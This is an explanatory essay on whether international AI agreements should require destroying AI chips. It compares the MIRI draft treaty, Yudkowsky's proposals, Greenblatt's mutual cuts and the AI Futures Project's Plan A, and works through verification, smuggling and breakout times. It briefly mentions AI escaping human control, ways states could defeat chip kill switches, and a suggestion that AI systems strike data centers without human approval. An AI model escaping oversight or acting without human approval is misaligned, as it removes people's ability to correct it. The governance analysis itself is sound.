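# Should an international AI agreement require destroying existing compute above agreed limits?

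## Who has proposed destroying AI chips, and what exactly did they propose?

Developers build the most capable AI systems in data centers that hold tens of thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic those systems need. Some researchers fear that AI far more capable than people could escape human control, and several of them have drafted or sketched international agreements to slow or stop its development. Any such agreement has to settle whether members can keep using the chips they already own, freely or under inspection, or must switch them off or destroy them. Few published proposals make destruction a general duty. Neither Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 magazine essay nor a 2025 draft agreement from the institute he co-founded does so.

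Negotiators would target chips because the other ingredients of AI, algorithms and data, are hard to control: they are information that anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects that a government can count, locate and refuse to sell, and very few firms can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips inside them, and ASML builds all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines on which this production depends.

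In these proposals, *compute* means the hardware, mainly AI chips, that people use to train and run AI systems. *Training* creates or changes an AI model by adjusting its internal parameters, and *inference* runs a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The same chips can usually do both. Because chips differ in speed, drafters convert them into *H100-equivalents*, named after Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. H100-equivalents measure how fast hardware can compute, while *FLOP* (floating-point operations) count the arithmetic steps in a training run.

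### Three limits and four treatments

"Limiting compute" can mean any of three rules. A limit on training runs caps the FLOP a developer may use to train a single model. A limit on clusters caps the number of chips an owner may connect without inspectors present. A stock cap limits the total computing capacity a state may hold.

A limit on training does not require a state to own fewer chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At the same rate, a state with 100,000 H100s could obey a training limit of 10^24 FLOP for years and then reach it in under three hours.

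An agreement creates a surplus only if it caps the amount of compute a state may hold and sets that cap below what the state already has. A state with one million H100-equivalents that agrees to a cap of 400,000 has to get rid of 600,000. Under a training limit, it could keep all one million and use them for inference.

The mildest option for existing chips is a forward-only limit, which restricts only chips made or installed after the agreement starts. Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building new data centers works this way. Under monitored retention, owners keep their chips in declared facilities, where inspectors check that they run only permitted work. Power-off leaves the chips intact but idle. Destruction is the only one of the four options that a government cannot later reverse.

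### Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published his essay in *TIME* in March 2023. He asked governments to shut down all large training runs and all large clusters of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. He wanted them to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and to lower the cap over the years as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed. He wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted governments to track every GPU sold and, if a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

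Yudkowsky's proposal combines a limit on training runs with power-off. Its falling ceiling applies to training, not to the chips a country holds, so it creates no surplus chips to destroy. He set out no scheme for scrapping clusters that their owners had shut down. He proposed destroying hardware only if it belonged to a country that defied the ban.

A treaty can require compliant members to destroy their own chips, or it can allow others to destroy a violator's chips as enforcement. It can include either provision without the other. A government that does not intend to build a secret facility might accept the risk of a strike on one, but still refuse to destroy hardware it has paid for.

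The airstrike sentence drew most of the attention, partly because Yudkowsky added that states should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some readers thought he was advocating nuclear attack. He later clarified that he meant conventional strikes by states to enforce an international agreement. Critics replied that bombing a data center in Russia or China would be an act of war even with conventional weapons, and could well escalate. This is a fair objection to the enforcement plan, but it doesn't apply to whether members should destroy their own chips, which the essay did not discuss.

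### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted treaty language for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and maintain the technical rules.

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers must report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and get approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. These limits would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

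Under Article V, each member has 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab might own. Owners keep their chips. A large data center can stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Chips in declared facilities can keep running existing AI services.

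These provisions let members keep their chips under monitoring, with no cap on the total. A member that declares two million chips and lets inspectors watch them complies as fully as one that declares two thousand. Article VI.7 comes closest to limiting quantity. It allows the Executive Council to restrict annual production of new chips, but its stated aim is to permit replacement of aging chips and "modest expansion." Scher and colleagues considered destroying all existing chips but decided against it because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use.

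They did, however, write in several circumstances under which chips go dark, change hands or cease to exist.

Under Article VII.3, if the Technical Body judges that it cannot be sure enough what some hardware is doing, the operator must switch that hardware off, and inspectors must keep confirming that it stays off. Such shutdowns might not be rare in the early years. Scher and colleagues expect that, with current technology, members would have to choose between continuous on-site monitoring and shutting chips down until better verification tools mature.

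Article V.7 covers ordinary disposal. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working chips until the Technical Body has coordinated certification of their destruction. Members may not destroy chips on their own, and they may not salvage or resell components without permission. The clause prevents members from recording chips as disposed of and moving them elsewhere, but it does not require members to dispose of any chips. A later agreement on deeper cuts could use the same procedure to certify destruction.

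If the Executive Council finds that a member has violated the agreement, Article XI.3 allows it to "require relinquishment of AI hardware." The draft leaves open whether relinquished chips would be destroyed or transferred to another owner. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China could presumably each block such an order against itself.

Article XII builds on Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal. It allows a member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions are cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, or military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. Scher and colleagues call them a last resort, to be used only after sanctions and other pressure, except in emergencies. The acting state must publish its reasons, name its targets and state the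 conditions under which it will stop. One of those conditions is verified surrender or destruction of the clusters, so a targeted state could end the confrontation by destroying the chips itself.

The heaviest obligation falls on a state that leaves. Article XV requires a member to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, either move all of its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places under Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. No other clause could require a state that has broken no rule to give up its entire covered stock. Even this clause does not require destruction, because the state may ship the hardware abroad instead.

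A departing government might not comply. A state that leaves to build forbidden AI would have a strong reason to keep its chips, and Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed. They mention stronger measures that negotiators could add: kill switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, hardware locks that need continuing approval from several countries, or data centers located in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the equipment if its owner withdrew. The draft's withdrawal clause includes none of these, although Article VII lists remote deactivation among the methods that the Technical Body might adopt.

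### Destruction as part of the bargain

The clearest proposal for mutual chip destruction is only a few sentences long. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggested in a post on X and LessWrong that the United States and China could each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached some level of capability. He was answering the common complaint that nobody could verify a US–China deal to slow AI down. He argued that it is hard to check that a working chip isn't being used to advance AI capabilities, but easy to check that a chip no longer works.

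Greenblatt thought this deal was probably worse than a well-executed comprehensive agreement, under which the same chips could be used for safety research or ordinary economic work. Its advantage is that the inspectors' job would be easier, provided that each side has a good idea of how many chips the other started with (a point that other commenters disputed).

Greenblatt specified neither the fraction nor the capability level, and both would matter a great deal. Suppose one country holds ten million H100-equivalents and the other two million. If each destroys half, they keep five million and one million. The absolute gap shrinks, but the leader still has five times as much. If both countries were instead capped at two million, the leader would have to destroy eight million chips and the other side none. Greenblatt's wording suggests the first kind of deal, which needs no agreed ceiling.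 His proposal also doesn't cover chips made afterwards, so the two governments would need a separate limit on production if they wanted the reduction to last.

Because of the capability condition, neither side would scrap any chips on signing. Both would first have to agree that AI had crossed the capability threshold, by which point the chips would be at their most valuable to them.

Greenblatt's post also circulated with a reference to one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The title of Kokotajlo's post, "Cull the GPUs," expresses the same idea more bluntly.

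David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, would go much further than Greenblatt. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, Krueger (2026) proposes getting rid of all advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. He wrote the piece after watching a documentary that, he says, offered viewers a choice between a government that spies on everything they do and terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons. He proposes removing the hardware as an alternative to both. One advantage is that nobody would have to monitor what the chips were computing, although somebody would still have to make sure that no one was rebuilding the factories. Greenblatt's partial cut would leave both countries with an AI industry, while Krueger's plan would remove the hardware that such an industry needs.

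### Plans that keep the chips

Most other proposals for strict limits restrict how people use hardware but don't require them to destroy it. In *Keep the Future Human*, for example, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calls for hard caps on the computation used to train a model and on the rate at which a model may run. Security features in the chips would help enforce both caps. An owner who stays under them can keep any number of chips.

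Kokotajlo's group has also published a plan that keeps existing chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario whose main branch, "Plan A," is what the group recommends rather than what it predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down and then pause, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, of which the group estimates they could find 98.5 percent. They then move both new and existing chips into licensed data centers, called "whitesites," where each side's auditors can see what the other is running.

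This is also monitored retention, but on a larger scale and for a different purpose. Scher and colleagues want to keep old models running while development stops, whereas the AI Futures Project wants much more AI, under supervision. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox report that countries in the scenario use a cap-and-trade system for compute to limit growth to one doubling a year. Because the cap keeps rising, nobody has surplus chips to destroy.

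Plan A includes destroying compute as a threat. A government that broke the deal would expect to lose its data centers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists "mutually assured compute destruction" among the ideas that readers will take away from the plan. He calls it a version of MAIM, or mutual assured AI malfunction, an earlier proposal under which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical essay on LessWrong, objects that governments could also use such a threat for other purposes. If China depended less on GPUs than the United States did, it might gain by crippling everyone's compute, and both governments would know it.

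The AI Futures Project also sketches an alternative, Plan S, a global pause that its supporters hope would last for decades, and says that it "might even be better than Plan A." When the scenario came out, one reader asked why two governments with so much resolve would not destroy a large share of existing GPUs, dismantle the chip factories and their lithography machines, and disperse the teams that knew how to build them. Someone from the project replied that this would be a variant of Plan S, and plausibly as good as Plan A or better. Their reservation was that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs might have a much larger advantage if other chips had been destroyed than if they were still running under monitoring.

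## What would destruction achieve that a limit on new chips would not?

The main security argument for destroying chips is that it would lengthen *breakout time*, the time a state would need to build the prohibited AI after abandoning an agreement. A state that had kept its chips could start training on the day it expelled the inspectors, whereas a state without chips would first have to make or smuggle new ones, giving other governments longer to notice and respond.

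Scher and colleagues concede that their own draft might make breakout time too short because it leaves chips in existence. If the world decommissioned both the chips and their supply chain, they think a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild the infrastructure. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also estimates that replicating the supply chain would take over a decade, even for technologically advanced countries, because the existing chain took decades of innovation and investment.

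Most of that decade is the time it would take to rebuild the chip factories. If a treaty scrapped every AI chip but left TSMC's plants running, a state that could buy from TSMC would only have to wait for it to fill the orders.

Scher and colleagues still prefer tracking and inspection, which they expect would stop a rogue state if other governments were willing to enforce the rules. They don't think longer breakout time is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips." They also want to use access to chips as an inducement to join their coalition. Members may own and run AI chips under supervision, while outsiders generally can't buy them. Destroying everyone's chips would remove that inducement. Scher and colleagues admit they may not have struck the best balance.

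### How much time a cut buys

The minimum time for a training run is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the chips perform each second. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 10^20 FLOP per second. It would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in just under three hours, and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025, in about 58 days. If the owner destroyed 90 percent of the chips, the remaining 10,000 would need about 28 hours for the smaller run and 580 days for the larger one.

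Destroying half of a cluster doubles the time it needs for a given amount of computation, destroying 90 percent multiplies that time by ten, and destroying 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred. Most of the delay therefore comes from destroying the last few percent.

Major powers own far more than 100,000 chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, put total world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A country with five million that destroyed 90 percent of them would still have 500,000. If it could link them all, it could finish the larger run in under 12 days. To stretch that to 580 days, it would have to destroy 99.8 percent of its stock. A deal like Greenblatt's, in which each side destroys a fraction of its chips, would have to set that fraction very high to prevent a training run of this size.

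Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require, so these figures only illustrate how the time changes with the number of chips. AI development also involves a great deal of experimentation beyond any single training run, and experiments may not slow down in proportion to the chips available. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a US–China pause and assumes that the pace of research doubles only when research compute quadruples. On that assumption, cutting research compute by 90 percent would slow a country's own research to about a third of its former pace, rather than a tenth.

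Better software would also shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, software progress would offset a tenfold cut in chips in about two years and one month. The remaining 10,000 chips could then train an equally capable model in the same 58 days that 100,000 chips would have needed at the start. If the computation needed fell tenfold each year, the offset would take one year. Progress can also come in jumps, and Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A gain of that size would offset most of a 90 percent cut in chips.

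The state with fewer chips would still take ten times as long as it would have with all of them, but the delay would shrink. At the start, destruction would lengthen the time from 58 days to 580, a delay of 522 days. After those two years, it would lengthen the time from about six days to 58, a delay of about 52 days. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as hardware. Without such restrictions, Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and destroying data-center chips would not reduce that danger.

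### If the agreement limits only new chips

A limit on new chips alone would avoid having to find and scrap hardware that people already own. Its supporters can argue that old chips wear out and new ones will soon outnumber them, so an agreement on new production will before long cover nearly all the world's computing power.

Scher and colleagues answer that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could finish its 58-day run whether the rest of the world had 15 million chips or 150 million. They make this point to explain why inspectors must find existing chips, but it doesn't show that anyone must destroy them. The defense also works only if factories keep making enough new chips to outnumber the old ones. If the agreement stops production, the old chips remain the whole stock until they wear out.

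That could take a while, because rapid growth means much of the existing compute is new. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the amount of new capacity was doubling every nine months. Chip lifetimes are less certain. Scher and colleagues say only that the lifecycle is typically "a few years." The table shows how much computing capacity would remain after a complete halt in production if every chip worked perfectly until a fixed age and then failed.

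| Years after the halt | Output had doubled yearly, five-year life | Output had doubled every nine months, five-year life | Output had doubled every nine months, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 98% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 0% |
| 4 | 52% | 61% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If capacity doubles every year, about half of all the capacity ever built is less than a year old when production stops, so about half is still working four years later. Faster growth before the halt would leave a larger share working. Real chips would fail gradually, and owners who couldn't buy replacements would probably run them longer than they do now.

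Software would improve over the same four years. If its efficiency tripled each year, the surviving half of the stock could train a model of given capability about 40 times as fast as the full stock could have when production stopped. If the parties had also destroyed 90 percent of their chips at the start, the chips still working would be about four times as fast as the original stock. Destruction helps much more than waiting for chips to wear out, but neither offsets four years of unrestricted algorithmic progress.

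If countries pause AI development but keep adding compute, a country that cheats can catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. Halting chip production would prevent this without destroying any existing chips. In Gan's model, two countries pause while their compute doubles every six months, and one is six months behind the other. If the country that is behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of pausing it would need 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74. The gap in capability stays the same, so the whole decline comes from the added compute. In this example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months, though the numbers are illustrative.

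Destruction without a production limit would achieve very little. If output keeps doubling every nine months, factories will make about as much capacity in the next nine months as in all previous years combined. They could replace the capacity lost in a 90 percent cut in a little over eight months. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom could replace the world's entire stock as of January 2026 in about two years.

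An agreement that requires destroying chips has to control chip factories too. The MIRI draft already gives chip sales between members a presumption of approval but requires consensus on the Executive Council for sales of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues also considered banning all new AI chips as a fallback if governments couldn't monitor production or prevent smuggling.

Limiting production early could also reduce how much compute has to be destroyed later. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this argument against the AI Futures Project's plan, which pauses software progress around 2030 but lets the amount of compute grow. Forethought estimates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would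 make an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might then take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

Forethought would rather hold hardware down and let software advance slowly, partly because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments that found they needed more compute could build it, but removing excess compute would mean scrapping data centers and factories their economies had come to depend on. The AI Futures Project's preference also has a safety argument. With plenty of compute, developers can get more capability from large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of from smaller models whose reasoning they can't. Forethought calls this "a big deal" and only leans towards limiting hardware.

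How much the extra compute matters also depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster changes little. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, building up the stock could create a new danger.

### Disabling chips without destroying them

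Governments could try to get a similar delay by reversible means, most simply by switching the chips off. This makes cheating easier to spot, because inspectors only have to confirm that nothing is running, but it adds almost nothing to breakout time. A state that expelled the inspectors could turn a 100,000-chip data center back on and finish the larger training run about two months later.

Remote disablement could add more. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that under Plan A, chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time. In Forethought's description, American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If the shutdown mechanism worked, a state that broke the deal would be left with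 a large stock of chips it could not use. But that state would have had years of physical access to the chips, and Forethought warns that it might have secretly disabled the mechanism before anyone tried to use it. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought chip security able to withstand a determined state was probably two to five years away.

The AI Futures Project's other method is to put new data centers where the rival can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that an attack there could be bloodless and needn't start a world war. The threat covers only compute built after the deal. Each country would also keep a reserve in "cold storage" roughly equal to the compute it had before, so destroying the new data centers would return the world to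 about where it started.

Forethought doubts that governments would detect a violation and destroy the data centers quickly enough, since an intelligence explosion might last only days. Its larger worry is that they wouldn't go through with it. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers but would expect to lose its own in return. In the plan's 2040 figures, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. With only the cold-storage chips left, the American advantage would be about ten to one, so China might well decide to race instead. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

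Forethought mentions one possible fix, which is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would deal with hesitation, but it would make false alarms more dangerous, because a human who hesitates might discover the mistake. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately exposed data centers could invite seizure, sabotage or a first strike, and that a false alarm could lead to their rapid destruction.

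Destroying chips in advance avoids these difficulties, because nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to wreck two economies. But the chips are then gone even if the agreement works perfectly or researchers later find a way to develop advanced AI safely.

### Is it still safe to leave the chips running?

The case for keeping chips depends on their permitted uses being harmless. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't "obviously seem capable enough" for inference to speed the creation of superintelligence much. They added that if AI could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures.

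That judgment applies only to the models that existed when it was made. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. The later an agreement starts, the closer existing models will be to that ability, and the weaker the case for letting them run. Scher and colleagues also expect that as models become more capable, checking what chips are used for would become harder, more expensive and perhaps impossible.

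A ban on training would stop existing models from improving, but they would keep the research ability they already had. Members could keep running them on every chip in a declared data center, and some of those copies could be looking for better algorithms. The MIRI draft prohibits such research, but inspectors would have trouble noticing it. Scher and colleagues expect dangerous work by an existing model to be much harder to detect than the training of a new one. One measure they suggest is connecting chips with slow network cables, which would leave enough bandwidth for inference but not for large-scale training. Those cables would still allow a model to design AI experiments, just as they would allow it to answer customers' questions.

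Some policy proposals still treat inference as the safer use of compute. In *Import AI 468* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized a set of recommendations on automated AI research, including one that would let governments move compute and talent "towards inference and the development of new AI applications." This shift makes sense if the chips serve customers, but less so if their owners can quietly use the same models for AI research.

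If existing models can do useful AI research, governments have a reason to reduce the number of running chips even while every state remains in the agreement. A state with fewer chips can run fewer copies of these models, so the algorithmic progress that shortens breakout time should slow. A limit on new chips would leave all existing chips available for this research. Switching chips off would stop them from being used for it as completely as destroying them would, for as long as the state let inspectors in. Destroying them would also protect against the state later turning them back on.

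## Could each side check that the other had destroyed enough?

A government that destroys its own chips needs to be confident that the other side has destroyed the chips it handed over and isn't hiding others. Inspectors can confirm the destruction by watching a machine shred the chips. Almost all the difficulty lies in finding hidden chips, since inspectors can't be sure that an owner handed over every chip it had.

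### From the count to the certificate

The United States and China would first have to agree on a baseline count of the chips each side holds before destruction begins. Without that count, neither could work out how many chips make up half of a stock. Each government would declare its chips, and the other would compare the declaration with production records, sales records and its own intelligence.

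The MIRI draft already contains most of the later steps, although Scher and colleagues wrote them mainly for chips that stay in use. Each member submits a register of its covered clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days. To move chips, a member gives 14 days' notice, waits for approval and lets inspectors watch the transfer. At the destruction site, inspectors could match each chip to the register, watch the process and record it in a certificate. The draft leaves the details of destruction to a future annex. Members would then keep looking for undeclared chips through intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one member demands access to a suspect site in another.

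If a treaty set a quota for destruction, negotiators would have to change the rule that broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Otherwise, a government could fill part of its quota with hardware that had already failed. Inspectors would need to test a sample of chips before destroying them and credit only working capacity.

### What a 5 percent error does

Greenblatt's proposal for mutual destruction depends on each side having a good estimate of the other's total compute. He thought intelligence agencies could probably estimate this to within 5 percent, which would be enough for a minimal version of the deal. He also didn't expect governments to start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records should exist.

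One reader replied that such confidence was hard to justify. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip output by Bloomberg and by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, differ by 50 percent, and the reader doubted that American or Chinese agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. The two countries might also refuse to trust production documents from each other's chipmakers.

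The same reader pointed out that a counting error matters more when the cut is deeper. Suppose a country with one million H100-equivalents agrees to destroy 90 percent and keep 100,000. If the other side has missed 50,000, the country keeps 150,000, which is 50 percent more than intended. With a 50 percent cut, the same error would leave it with 550,000 instead of 500,000, only 10 percent more than intended.

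| Agreed cut | Chips it should keep | Chips it keeps if 50,000 go uncounted | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 550,000 | 10% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 150,000 | 50% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 60,000 | 500% |

As a multiple of the limit, a country's excess compute equals the uncounted share of its original stock divided by the share it may keep. With a 99 percent cut, the counting error would undo most of the delay that the cut was meant to cause. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 580 days on 10,000 H100s, but 60,000 could finish it in 97.

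An overestimate also causes trouble. If China overestimated the United States' stock by 50,000 chips, it would demand an explanation for hardware that didn't exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the challenges of checking AI agreements. A government can prove that it owns a chip by showing it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it owns no others.

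The Huawei figures cover only one company's output in one year, so they are weaker evidence against Greenblatt than they first appear. If Huawei's chips made up a fifth of China's stock, 50 percent more of them would raise the total by 10 percent. That is still twice his margin of error, and smuggling makes the total much less certain.

### Smuggled chips

Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, in breach of American export controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips of various kinds for 2024 alone, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

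Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It started with indictments and press investigations, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or left legitimate supply chains. It discounted these allegations somewhat, then scaled up the total by assuming that authorities and journalists detect between 10 and 80 percent of such diversion, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of resellers in China by the amount each probably sells and adjusted for chips that bypass resellers, which gave a median of 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

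For a baseline count, the uncertainty about China's compute matters more than the central estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that China acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, but the full range of smuggling estimates puts it anywhere from 1.5 million to 2.8 million. The true total could therefore be about 20 percent below the central estimate or 50 percent above it, even if everyone agreed on Huawei's output.

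Intelligence agencies presumably know more than Epoch AI does. The Chinese government could also find many of these chips if it wanted to, since selling them is legal in China and the smugglers were hiding them from American officials, not from Beijing. The United States would still have to decide whether to believe what China reported. Smuggling also gives a reason to doubt Greenblatt's expectation that normal records will exist, because the manufacturer's records for these chips may end with a buyer in another country.

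### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find the largest clusters almost immediately after the agreement enters into force, and the smallest after about two years. They assume that governments will have begun tracking chips before the agreement takes effect. The table lists the methods they rate as most useful to foreign verifiers. They also rely on mandatory reporting and whistleblowers for clusters of every size.

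| Deadline | Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 | Satellite and aerial images, power monitoring, supply-chain records, inspections |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | Supply-chain records, inspections, black-market monitoring |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | Supply-chain records, inspections, black-market monitoring |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | Supply-chain records, black-market monitoring |

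Large clusters stand out because of their electricity use. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts and 100,000 need 70, not counting cooling. Facilities of that size need substations and transmission lines that show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminum smelters and other heavy users of electricity to check that none contains a data center. For clusters of around 100 chips or fewer, domestic police and regulators have better tools than foreigners, such as sting operations and offers to buy the chips.

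Most of the world's compute would be easy to check. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99 percent of it sits in large data centers that governments could declare. The other 1 percent would still have been 150,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, when 15 million existed. These chips belong to many owners and would be a serious danger only if somebody brought them together or linked them over a network.

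However, the chips may not need to be in one place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that better methods for distributed training could let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out a large training run together. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centers.

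This advice applies even more to an agreement on destruction. A government that planned to break out later could keep its hidden chips in storage until then, where they would use no electricity and give off no heat. Satellites and power meters would help little until the government installed the chips, so inspectors would depend mainly on sales records and informants.

Owners would also have a stronger reason to hide their chips if declaring them meant having them destroyed, unless someone paid the owners for the loss. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a company that declares its chips can keep using them under supervision.

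Inspectors can only watch chips they know about, so keeping chips under inspection instead of destroying them would still require an accurate count. But a miscount matters more after a very deep cut in compute, when a hidden cluster could be the largest in the world.

### Checking what the remaining chips do

Keeping chips under monitoring requires the same count as destroying them, plus continuous checks on every declared chip. As *If you can't trust, then verify* explains, governments could in theory stop the development of human-level AI by seizing or destroying all the chips capable of training it. If they want to allow some uses and forbid others, they need a way to tell the permitted uses from the forbidden ones.

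Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator logs everything the chips do and a verifier re-runs a sample of the logged jobs to see whether the results match. If the log is accurate and too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run, the operator has complied. The verifier would have to re-run the jobs in a data center that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which the researchers call "a tall order."

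They are more hopeful about slow network links, which can carry a chatbot's answers but would delay the large updates that groups of chips send each other during training. An update to a model with one trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send over a link limited to 10 megabytes per second. But developers can train with smaller or less frequent updates, and there has been little research on how well this works across thousands of racks.

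Another option is to build the checks into the hardware. If Anyone Builds It notes that inspectors need physical access to monitor today's chips, but that remote checks might be enough for new chips with better security. Scher and colleagues gave an estimate, from a 2024 report, that secure on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that report. Less secure versions might take only months. Governments would then have to wait for factories to produce the new chips or for engineers to retrofit the old ones. Scher and colleagues thought retrofitting could take one to two years if authorities were already tracking the chips.

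Work on verification attracted more support in 2026. In July, leading figures at all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, reports that the Trump administration is exploring location verification for AI chips. This would help inspectors count chips but wouldn't show what the chips are computing.

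The technology for checking how chips are used is still some way from ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three conditions, any one of which would convince its author that inspectors could restrict chips to inference well enough to slow training substantially. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-check outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01 percent of the capacity for hidden messages remained. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions. In an initial test by Amodo Design, provably wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to under an hour, still much longer than a few minutes. Astral Codex Ten notes that even the AI Futures Project's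 Plan A, which relies heavily on on-chip controls, allows for cruder kill switches in case the better technology is late.

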